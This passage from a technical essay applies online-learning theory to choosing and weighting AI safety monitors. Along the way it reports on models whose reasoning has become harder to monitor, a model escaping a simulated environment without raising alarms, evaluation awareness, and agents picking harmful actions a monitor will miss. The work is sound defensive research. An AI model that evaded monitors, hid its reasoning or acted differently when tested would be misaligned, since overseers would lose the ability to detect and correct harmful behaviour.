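The comparator is also stronger than Liu and Helmbold's, since a good committee can beat its best member, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about the crowd's collective quality. Liu and Liu describe these assumptions as mild. They may be reasonable for thousands of people who work separately, but eight monitors are a much smaller crowd and may be built on the same few language models. Liu and Liu also describe ways to filter out dishonest or incompetent labelers. A filter that relies on the majority can't remove the majority, so in the example with two copies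 it would be more likely to remove C.

### How correlated are language models' errors?

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' output, and a panel of these judges is an obvious source of reference answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the judges on such a panel are from one another. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. The study treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

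The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $k$ judges into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items, and wrong on 9.1% of those. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions on which the human annotators disagreed too. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes.

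Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even stronger correlation among newer models. The study asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On RewardBench, a general test of such judgements, the three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences that includes judgements of safety, the correlation was 0.60 and the three judges amounted to 1.4 effective votes. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the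 safety pairs, below the judges' average accuracy of 71%.

Weaker models added some independence. On RewardBench, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. On the safety pairs, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 2.0 to 3.1 and the majority's accuracy from 67% to 71%. On RewardBench, however, the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% versus 93.3%), so greater independence didn't always produce a better reference.

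The average correlation also doesn't determine how much harm shared errors do. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a small group. Concentrated errors can make majority decisions worse even as the measured correlation falls. The pool with two copies and C has an average correlation of 1/3 and 1.8 effective votes, but its majority is no better than a single copy.

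Neither paper tested monitors of an agent's actions, or cases as unbalanced as rare harm. Still, correlations of this size are large enough to defeat the corrected loss. If a candidate has error rate $\gamma$, disagrees with the reference on a share $D$ of actions, and is wrong together with it on a share $w$, then

$$\gamma=D-e+2w.$$

The corrected loss assumes that the candidate's and reference's errors are independent, so that $w=\gamma e$. Suppose that each is wrong on 20% of actions and that their errors have Kohli's average correlation of 0.39. They are both wrong on about 10% of actions and disagree on 19.5%. The corrected loss gives the candidate an estimated error rate of about −1%, so the learner would prefer it to an independent monitor whose true error rate is 5%.

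An estimated error rate clearly below zero is a sign that the assumptions don't hold. In the example with two copies, the corrected loss gives C its true error rate of 5% but gives each copy −33%. Weaker dependence can leave every estimate plausible. If the developer knows that the reference is wrong on 20% of actions but assumes nothing about $w$, C's disagreement rate of 23% shows only that its error rate is between 3% and 43%.

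### How far better aggregation helps

Statistical methods can estimate each judge's reliability from the judges' verdicts and weight their votes accordingly. Kohli tested the best-known method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979. Without using any labels, it alternates between estimating the true answers from the judges' error rates and estimating the error rates from those answers. On the main dataset, it was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On the other three, it ranged from 0.1 points worse than the majority vote to 0.8 points better. The best single judge beat both methods on those three datasets by 1.7 to 6.6 points, but the developer would need true labels to identify that judge.

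Hossain and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to choose the voting rule for a panel of judges. The options are a simple majority, a 75% supermajority, a rule that discounts agreement between correlated judges, and a rule that looks for support outside a group with a known weakness. On eight factuality datasets, with 100 human-labelled examples for each, the method chose the simple majority every time. The trusted labels help check the voting rule, but they don't supply independent evidence that the panel lacks.

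For the same reason, the developer can't infer $w$ from the verdicts. To measure it, the developer would have to audit some of the actions on which the candidate and the reference agree, and those audits could also score the candidates directly. The reference can still reduce the number of audits needed, but only to a limited extent if it is no better than the candidates. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its errors can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

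## When reliability changes over time

Most of the guarantees so far compare the learner with a single candidate used in every round. That comparison is useful only if the best candidate stays good. If a monitor is excellent in spring but poor by autumn, a developer could have low regret relative to it and still let a lot of harm through.

### Why reliability changes

A monitor can become less reliable even if no one changes it. The developer may replace the agent with a new model that behaves differently, or customers may put the agent to new uses. Attackers also find new tricks. Evaluations become less reliable when their answers leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

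One recent example involves monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable", and monitoring the reasoning worked much better than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a decline. OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer, and compared the monitor's judgements with known labels. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. So did monitors that saw everything, but monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

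Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two. OpenAI traces some of the apparent improvement for action-only monitors to the monitor's mistakes about the older model.

Hedge responds only to differences between candidates' losses, so what matters most for choosing a monitor is whether the candidates' order changed. OpenAI does not report such a change, since monitors that read the reasoning still clearly outperformed those that saw only actions. In a British government test, the order was reversed, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report by the Brazilian news outlet Exame. GPT-6.2 Astra served as the monitor and missed 19% of the records in which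 the earlier GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation, so this is weak evidence of a general reversal.

Other reports suggest that the decline will continue. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this struggle as reassuring, since it would make hiding things from a monitor difficult. Six months later, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time in one range of lengths, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the model before that. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied this ability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. It calls both imperfect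 proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for a monitor that saw only actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to break out of the most weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the model was a pre-release version without its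 usual safeguards. The figure for the newest model tested was 32%. Action-only monitors therefore did better on a new model in OpenAI's tests but worse on new models in the institute's, so a developer can't count on either type of monitor to stay reliable.

### How Hedge falls behind

Suppose monitor X's loss is 0.1 per round lower than monitor Y's for 5,000 rounds. The developer then installs a new model, and Y's loss becomes 0.1 per round lower than X's. Hedge's weights depend only on total losses, and X's total is 500 lower when the model changes, so Y needs another 5,000 rounds to catch up. The table uses the running example's learning rate of 0.041 and assumes that X and Y are the only monitors.

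| After round | X's lead in total loss | Probability of following X |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | over 99.9999% |
| 7,500 | 250 | 99.996% |
| 9,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 9,500 | 50 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 10,500 | −50 | 12% |

A different learning rate would not make the crossover happen sooner, because the two weights are equal only when the total losses are equal. A higher rate makes the switch more abrupt. The lag grows with the length of X's good record, so after 50,000 good rounds, cancelling X's lead would take 50,000 bad ones.

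Over the 10,000 rounds, Hedge loses 500 more than a developer who switched from X to Y at the right moment. Its regret is still almost exactly zero, because X and Y finish with the same total loss and Hedge's expected loss equals theirs. The regret bound holds, but it only compares Hedge with using X or Y throughout, which is a poor standard when the better choice changes partway through.

A guarantee relative to a trusted baseline has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues' algorithm COMPASS-Hedge limits regret relative to a chosen baseline to the order of $\log^2T$. If the baseline is X, this guarantee doesn't help after the change, because X is no longer reliable.

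When the developer knows the date of a change, such as the release of a new model, the simplest remedy is to restart Hedge with equal weights. With $m$ changes there are $m+1$ periods, and adding up their separate regret bounds gives at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\,T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For 8 monitors, 10,000 actions and 5 changes, this is about 250. But each restart discards all the evidence, including evidence about monitors that the change didn't affect. Restarting at the right times also requires knowing when attackers have found a new method, which they don't reveal.

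### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, showed how to follow changes without knowing when they happen. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the comparator as splitting the rounds into segments, selecting a candidate for each segment, and adding up the selected candidates' losses. Regret relative to the best sequence of candidates with at most $m$ changes is the *switching regret*. It is harder to keep low than ordinary regret because the learner knows neither where the segments begin nor which candidate is best in each.

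Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm, Fixed Share, adds one step to Hedge. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It draws a candidate with probabilities $p_{t,i}$ and follows its verdict.
2. It applies Hedge's update, which gives new shares $v_{t,i}=p_{t,i}e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}}\big/\sum_jp_{t,j}e^{-\eta\ell_{t,j}}$.
3. It takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of every candidate's share and divides the total equally among all $N$ candidates:

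$$p_{t+1,i}=(1-\alpha)\,v_{t,i}+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

After step 3, every share is at least $\alpha/N$, however badly a candidate has done, so a candidate can recover quickly. Under Hedge, Y's share had fallen to about one billionth by round 5,000, and it had to recover from there. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out that with $\alpha=0$ the candidates never share weight and past losses count forever, as in Hedge, while with $\alpha=1$ the learner starts every round with the same fixed weights and learns nothing.

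The regret bound follows from Hedge's. Imagine a pool whose members are all the possible sequences of candidates, one candidate per round. There are $N^T$ of them, far too many to list, but Fixed Share gives exactly the probabilities that Hedge would give on this pool for one particular choice of starting weights. A sequence's starting weight is $1/N$ for its first candidate, multiplied by at least $1-\alpha$ for each round in which it keeps the same candidate and by $\alpha/N$ for each change. In Hedge's bound for unequal starting weights, $\ln(1/q)$ replaced $\ln N$ for a member with starting share $q$. For a sequence with $m$ changes, $\ln(1/q)$ is at most

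$$C=(m+1)\ln N+m\ln\frac1\alpha+(T-1-m)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}.$$

The best choices are $\alpha=m/(T-1)$ and $\eta=\sqrt{8C/T}$, and the switching regret is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,C}{2}}.$$

In the running example with 5 changes, $C$ is about 55.5. Of this, 12.5 comes from not knowing which six candidates to follow and 43 from not knowing when to change. The bound is about 527, compared with 102 for a fixed best candidate. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), Herbster and Warmuth's original version doesn't let a candidate switch to itself. This lowers the bound to about 524.

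| Changes in 10,000 rounds | Hedge restarted at known times | Fixed Share, times unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 102 |
| 1 | 144 | 268 |
| 5 | 250 | 527 |
| 20 | 467 | 969 |
| 100 | 1,025 | 1,962 |

Fixed Share often does much better than its bound. Suppose X and Y are in a pool of eight monitors, and the other six are never better than the weaker of the two. With the settings for 5 changes, $\alpha$ is 0.0005 and $\eta$ is 0.21. While X is best, Y keeps about 0.3% of the weight. After the reversal, Y reaches half the weight in about 250 rounds instead of 5,000. Over the whole run, Fixed Share loses about 55 more than the best sequence, while Hedge lost 500 more. About 20 of the 55 comes from keeping 2% of the weight on worse monitors in case they improve.

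Fixed Share requires little extra work. It stores only $N$ weights, and its running time is proportional to the number of rounds times the number of candidates.

The developer has to guess $m$, the number of changes, in advance, but a moderate error is tolerable. With settings chosen for 5 changes, the bound is about 1,216 if there are 20 changes, compared with 969 for the right settings. If there are no changes, it is about 297, compared with 102 for the right settings.

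### Too little evidence between changes

In the running example, the total loss can't exceed about 110, so the bound of 527 is no more useful than Hedge's bound of 102 was. The small-loss bound also holds with $C$ in place of $\ln N$, and it is better. If the best sequence loses 3, the learner's regret is at most $\sqrt{2\times3\times55.5}+55.5\approx74$. That is still far more than the loss of 10 from never flagging anything. The six periods average fewer than two of the 10 harmful actions each, too few to show which of eight monitors has become the best.

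If the best evaluation changes even once over the 12 model releases, Fixed Share's bound is too weak to be useful. With 8 evaluations, the bound allows about 6.7 more wrong decisions than the best sequence of evaluations makes, while tossing a coin would give 6 wrong decisions on average.

Sometimes conditions change back, and a monitor that was best earlier becomes best again. For example, the best monitor might alternate between one suited to ordinary traffic and another suited to attacks. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) belongs to a line of work on this case, in which the learner mixes in some of its earlier weights so that a previously best monitor can regain weight faster. The possible gain is small with a pool of eight monitors. An ideal learner given the number of monitors in the best sequence (two), but not which ones, would have a bound of about 502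 instead of 527. With a pool of 1,000, the bound would fall from 650 to 549.

### Guarantees for every interval

Switching regret requires a limit on the number of changes. *Adaptive regret* avoids this by measuring regret over every interval of rounds separately and taking the worst result:

$$\max_{1\le r\le s\le T}\left(\sum_{t=r}^{s}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}-\min_{1\le i\le N}\sum_{t=r}^{s}\ell_{t,i}\right).$$

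A low value means that in every week of the log, the learner did nearly as well as the best monitor for that week. Hedge does not achieve this in the example with X and Y, where its regret relative to Y over the last 5,000 rounds is about 483.

Fixed Share passes, because every candidate starts every interval with a share of at least $\alpha/N$. Applying the same argument from the start of an interval of $n$ rounds gives a regret of at most

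$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{N}{\alpha}+(n-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)+\frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

With the settings for 5 changes, the bound is about 190 for any 5,000 consecutive rounds and 75 for any 1,000. For 100 rounds it is 49, about half the highest possible loss, so the guarantee is of little use for short episodes.

No single learning rate suits intervals of every length, so some algorithms run many copies of Hedge, each with a rate suited to how long it runs. The copies start at different times and last for 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and another layer weights them by their recent results. Regret over an interval of $n$ rounds can then grow like $\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding these bounds over the segments of a changing sequence also gives a bound on switching regret, without having to guess the number of changes.

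### Gradual change

A monitor may also decline a little with every small update to the agent, and then there is no sensible number of changes to count. *Dynamic regret* compares the learner with the best candidate in each single round. If $\mu_{t,i}$ is the expected loss of candidate $i$ in round $t$, the comparator's total is $\sum_t\min_i\mu_{t,i}$. To make a guarantee possible, the theory limits the total change in the expected losses:

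$$V=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_{1\le i\le N}\left|\mu_{t,i}-\mu_{t-1,i}\right|.$$

A simple method is to restart Hedge every $B$ rounds. Hedge's regret relative to the best fixed candidate in each block adds up to at most $(T/B)\sqrt{B\ln N/2}$. A candidate that is best at the start of a block can fall behind by at most twice the change within that block, which adds at most $2BV$ over all the blocks. The dynamic regret is therefore at most

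$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2B}}+2BV.$$

The block length $B$ should be short enough to avoid relying on stale evidence, but long enough to avoid discarding too much useful evidence. With the best $B$, the bound grows like $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $V$ is the total change in the losses and $T$ is the number of rounds. For 8 monitors, 10,000 actions and $V=0.5$, the best block length is about 296 rounds and the bound is about 889. This bound is the same whether the losses change in thousands of tiny steps or in five jumps of 0.1 each. If the developer knew that there were only five jumps, Fixed Share would give a lower bound of 527.

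### When only one monitor runs

Under bandit feedback, the learner can apply Fixed Share's extra step to EXP3's estimated losses. The bound becomes $\sqrt{2TNC}$, or about 2,979 for 5 changes. The bound is 577 for EXP3 without changes and 527 for Fixed Share with full information. For gradual change, restarting EXP3 raises the bound from 889 to about 2,821. The best block length rises from 296 rounds to about 940, because the learner needs more rounds to gather the same evidence.

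Changes in reliability are an even bigger problem for the fast rates possible with random losses. When the losses come from one fixed distribution and one monitor is clearly best, a bandit learner's regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$, because it runs the inferior monitors less and less often. But if the learner rarely runs a monitor, it will not detect when that monitor becomes the best one.

Suppose Y is worse than X by 0.1 and the learner runs Y $k$ times in 10,000 rounds, which adds $0.1k$ to regret. At some point, the learner goes about $10{,}000/k$ rounds without running Y. If Y becomes better than X by 0.1 at the start of that gap, the learner loses about $0.1\times10{,}000/k$ before it can detect the change. The two amounts are equal at $k=100$, where each is 10, and any other $k$ makes one of them larger. For $T$ rounds, the best $k$ is $\sqrt T$, so the possibility of a single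 change is enough to raise the growth rate of regret from $\log T$ to $\sqrt T$.

Shadow mode avoids the gap because the developer sees Y's verdicts all along. A developer who can't run every monitor on every action could run them all on a random sample of actions, as with the cascade, and keep doing so even when the choice seems settled.

### Monitors that join late or abstain

The pool of candidates can also change. A vendor may release a new monitor partway through, and some monitors judge only certain actions, such as shell commands. Learning theorists call candidates that are unavailable in some rounds *sleeping experts*. In each round, the learner chooses among the available candidates, and its regret relative to a candidate counts only the rounds in which that candidate was available.

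Hedge needs one small change to handle sleeping candidates. In each round, the learner draws from the awake candidates in proportion to their weights, then updates the weights as if every sleeping candidate had incurred the learner's expected loss for that round. Including the sleeping candidates this way doesn't change the weighted average loss, so Hedge's proof still works. The rounds when a candidate sleeps add nothing to the regret relative to it, because its assigned loss equals the learner's expected loss. The usual bound of 102 therefore limits the regret relative to each of the 8 candidates over the rounds when that candidate is awake.

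This can be a stronger guarantee than regret relative to the best single monitor. If one monitor judges only shell commands and another only file edits, the learner's total loss is at most 102 more than each monitor's on the actions that monitor judges. The guarantee is weak for a monitor that judges few actions, since 102 over 200 actions is about half the highest possible loss.

The learner sets a new monitor's starting weight as if the monitor had done as well as the learner over the 5,000 rounds it missed. If the learner gave it zero loss for those rounds, it would look better than any monitor that had made a mistake. Scoring the new monitor on stored actions is less useful here, because the agent may have changed since those actions were recorded.

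When candidates can abstain, the developer needs a rule for actions on which all of them do, such as blocking the action or sending it to a human. The developer should also check which actions each monitor abstains on, because a monitor that abstains whenever an action is hard to judge can have an excellent record on the rest. The guarantee does not cover how it would have done on the hard ones.

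### Changes that no learner can follow

If the best candidate can change in every round, no learner can have sublinear regret. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two monitors is right, and the other is wrong. Any learner will be wrong in half of the rounds on average, while the best sequence of monitors is never wrong. Over 10,000 rounds the expected regret is 5,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

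With 8 monitors and five changes, no method can guarantee a switching regret below about 174, even if the developer knows when the changes will come. This follows from applying the coin-toss argument to six equal periods. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, a longer run doesn't help. With one change every 100 rounds, Fixed Share's bound is about 0.20 per round after either 10,000 or a million rounds.

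### Noticing a change

All these algorithms learn from losses, so they can adapt to a change only as fast as new true outcomes arrive. Verdicts alone may not reveal a reversal, because X and Y can disagree just as often after it as before. A few audits would reveal it, but only if they cover disagreements from after the change.

Some changes are visible in the agent's actions, such as when it starts using a new tool. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) uses the idea of tracking the best expert to detect change points in a stream of data. A developer can use such a detector to decide when to order more audits, but not to identify which monitor is now best.

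Detecting a decline takes much longer when harmful actions are rare. In the running example, the best monitor misses 20% of harmful actions. Suppose a new model raises the monitor's miss rate to 60%, and the developer treats 5 or more misses in 10 harmful actions as a sign of decline. This test would catch the decline about 83% of the time and would give a false warning about 3% of the time if the miss rate were still 20%. But finding 10 harmful actions takes about 10,000 actions if investigators audit every one, and about 200,000 if they audit a random 5%. By then the developer may well have replaced the model again.

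A developer can get outcomes faster by planting harmful test actions among the real ones, because the outcomes of planted actions are known in advance. With fifty planted actions after each new release, the developer would detect a jump in a monitor's error rate from 20% to 60% almost at once. But planted actions measure reliability only on attacks the developer already knows about, and new kinds of attack are one of the main reasons monitors become less reliable.

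Flag counts alone can't show whether a monitor has become less reliable, because fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or more misses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cites this as evidence of better alignment, and other tests in the system card also favour Astra. But the same release made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed more. Distinguishing between these explanations would require audits of unflagged tasks.

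## When the monitored system or the monitors respond to the selection

In the previous section, monitors became more or less reliable for reasons unrelated to the learner's choices. But an agent may also behave differently because of which monitor the developer uses, and a monitor may give different verdicts because its weight depends on those verdicts. The recorded losses then no longer show how well another candidate would have done if the developer had chosen it.

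### Losses that depend on earlier choices

Unlike a loss fixed in advance, a *reactive* loss depends on the learner's earlier choices as well as the current one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write it as $f_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)$, where $I_t$ is the candidate that the learner follows in round $t$. Ordinary regret keeps the learner's actual history and changes only the current choice:

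$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},i).$$

*Policy regret* changes the whole history, so it asks what would have happened if the developer had used candidate $i$ from the start:

$$P_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(i,\dots,i).$$

The two kinds of regret are equal when losses are fixed in advance. When losses react to the learner's choices, ordinary regret compares the learner with an impossible situation, in which the developer uses candidate $i$ but the system still reacts to the learner's actual choices. A learner can choose badly and still have low ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues point out that if using one candidate makes every candidate fail in the next round, a learner that keeps choosing it has almost no regret, because the other candidates would have failed in the same rounds.

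### One early choice with a permanent effect

Suppose that an agent keeps permanent notes on how it works, and that the developer has two monitors, A and B. If A judges the agent's first action, the agent settles into a routine in which every later action is harmful and neither monitor flags any of them. If B judges the first action, every later action is harmless and neither monitor flags any. The losses per round after the first action are:

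| | A judged the first action | B judged the first action |
|---|---|---|
| **Following A now** | 1 | 0 |
| **Following B now** | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary regret is zero because it compares the rows within one column, while policy regret compares the columns. A learner that starts with equal weights picks A half the time, so its expected loss over 10,000 actions is about 5,000. Always using B would have led to no loss. Shadow mode doesn't reveal the problem, because all the verdicts and outcomes come from the same history.

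Arora and colleagues use this construction to prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Every learner follows some candidate in the first round with probability at least $1/N$, and the adversary can give that candidate the permanent effect. With 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, this forces a policy regret of about 1,250. Choosing at random does not prevent this, because the adversary only needs to know the probabilities.

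They also describe an attacker who defeats EXP3 by copying its calculations and setting each monitor's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. With 8 monitors, EXP3 then spreads its choices evenly and loses about 1/8 per round. If the developer had always used the same monitor, the attacker's calculations would have given that monitor a lower and lower probability, and its loss would have fallen toward zero.

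A developer may be able to avoid the impossibility result by observing more than one history. If the agent runs in many separate deployments that start from the same state, the developer can randomly assign a monitor to each and compare the total losses. Each deployment counts as one round, so 10,000 actions over 20 deployments provide only 20 rounds. The comparison fails if the deployments share notes or if attackers apply what they learned in one deployment to another.

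### Batching when memory is limited

Sublinear policy regret is possible if old choices stop mattering. An adversary has *memory* $m$ if the loss in a round depends only on the current choice and the $m$ choices before it. Arora and colleagues' remedy is to keep each candidate in use long enough for the effects of earlier choices to wear off. If the developer knows $m$, it works as follows:

1. The learner divides the rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$.
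2. It chooses one candidate for each batch and follows it throughout.
3. It ignores the losses from the first $m$ rounds of the batch and averages the rest.
4. It passes this average to a bandit algorithm such as EXP3, which treats the batch as a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the losses are the same as if the developer had always used the current candidate. If $R(J)$ is the bandit algorithm's regret bound for $J$ rounds, it applies to the $T/\tau$ batch averages, each of which represents $\tau-m$ rounds. The ignored rounds add at most $m$ per batch. When $\tau$ divides $T$ evenly, this gives

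$$\mathbb{E}[P_T]\le(\tau-m)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{mT}{\tau}.$$

Longer batches waste fewer rounds but allow fewer trials. With EXP3 and a well-chosen batch length $\tau$, the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$. The table uses EXP3's earlier bound for 8 monitors, with a maximum loss of 1 per action.

| Memory $m$ | Bound per action over 10,000 actions | Bound per action over 1 million actions |
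|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

The learner needs a bandit algorithm even if every monitor runs in shadow mode, because the other monitors judge actions that the agent took under the selected monitor, and the agent might have acted differently under another. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) accounts for such responses by comparing the learner with the best fixed policy, evaluated against the response that the adversary settles into after $m$ episodes of that policy.

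No algorithm can improve the growth rate by more than logarithmic factors. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that an adversary with a memory of 2 can force regret of order $T^{2/3}$ even if the learner sees every candidate's loss in every round. Shadow mode does help when earlier choices matter only through a fixed penalty for changing candidates, such as the work of installing a new monitor. Regret can then grow like $\sqrt T$ with full information, but still grows like $T^{2/3}$ with bandit feedback. However, the proven minimum regret has a small constant, so it is only about 12 for 10,000 actions, far below the thousands that batching allows. The proof also lets losses drift outside a fixed range.

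### Is the memory really limited?

An agent that looks back only a few rounds may still carry information forward indefinitely. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) show that a player can encode earlier events in its recent actions and then read them back. An agent that sees only its notes from the previous session can also keep information indefinitely if it copies those notes into the next session's.

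Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially. Once the last $L$ rounds are fixed, anything earlier can change the probability of an action by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, where $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $L=10$, the change is at most about 0.05%. An agent that keeps permanent notes or a model that has since been trained further may violate this assumption.

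Hu and colleagues allow unlimited memory in their analysis of COMPASS-Hedge and limit the size of the reaction instead. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest difference between two histories in any candidate's expected loss in round $t$. They assume that $\varepsilon_t$ sums to at most $C\sqrt n$ over any $n$ consecutive rounds, for some constant $C$. Replacing the learner's history with a comparator's then changes the comparator's total expected loss by at most $C\sqrt T$, so policy regret exceeds ordinary regret by at most that amount. For 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, Hedge's bound is 102 on ordinary regret and, with $C=1$, 202 on policy regret.

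A permanent effect, however small, eventually violates this condition. If an early choice adds 0.01 to every later loss, the total is 100 after 10,000 rounds, which is just within the limit for $C=1$. After a million rounds, the total is 10,000, but the limit is 1,000. A single run can't test the assumption, because it concerns what would have happened after different choices.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

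A learner can't always keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove this with a game that needs only two candidates. Suppose that changing monitors catches an attacker unprepared once, but disrupts monitoring in the following round:

- If the developer used the same monitor in the last two rounds and keeps it, the loss is 0.4.
- If the developer used the same monitor in the last two rounds and now changes it, the loss is 0.
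- If the last two rounds had different monitors, the loss is 1 whichever monitor the developer uses.

Each change leads to a loss of 0 and then 1, which is worse than two rounds at 0.4. The best policy is therefore to keep one monitor throughout. But ordinary regret gives the unused monitor a loss of 0 in every round, as if every round could be the first after a change. The best policy then has an ordinary regret of 0.4 per round, and any learner that avoids such regret has linear policy regret. (The paper's own example corresponds to a loss of 0.5 for keeping the monitor. At that value, a learner that changes monitors every second round keeps both kinds of regret low, so the proof needs a slightly lower value.)

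The conflict disappears if the other side pursues its own interests with a *stable* learning algorithm, meaning one whose choices would change little if its last $m$ observations had been different. Hedge and EXP3 are stable. Against such an algorithm, policy regret exceeds ordinary regret by at most order $m\sqrt T$. Fraudsters who gradually shift towards whatever has been profitable might fit this description, but an attacker who waits months for one chance to cause harm would not.

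### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. A model that can tell tests from real use can respond to being tested, though recognising a test doesn't mean it will behave differently. A single training run is also weak evidence about other models.

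If a model behaved well in the 20.6% of tests it recognised, and those tests were otherwise typical, an evaluation would understate its rate of harmful behaviour by about a fifth. An evaluation with obviously artificial tests could understate the rate by much more. Evaluation awareness can therefore change both the scores and which evaluation is best.

Ordinary regret still makes sense if the developer runs every evaluation on every model regardless of the weights, because the model then reacts to being tested and not to the learner's choice. Policy regret becomes relevant when the choice of evaluation affects later behaviour, for example when developers change the next model in response to the result.

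A model that can predict a monitor's errors is more dangerous. Standard learning theory treats the failures that remain after training as randomly distributed, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could strategically control them. In the running example, the best monitor misses 2 of 10 harmful actions. That record puts no limit on the monitor's future miss rate if the agent can choose harmful actions it expects the monitor to miss.

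### Training on the selected monitor's verdicts

A developer may also use a monitor's verdicts to train the agent, for example by penalising actions that the monitor flags, so the learner's choice of monitor changes the agent. Suppose monitor A catches 8 of 10 harmful actions, and monitor B catches 6, including both that A misses. The learner reasonably selects A, and the developer trains the agent on A's verdicts.

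Training could remove the 8 kinds of harmful action that A flags. This would be a real improvement, but the 2 remaining harmful actions would be ones that A misses and B catches. Training could also change only the form of the harmful actions, so that all 10 remained and A flagged none of them. A's record would look the same in both cases, because A would no longer flag anything. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs to audit unflagged actions or use a monitor whose verdicts played no part in training.

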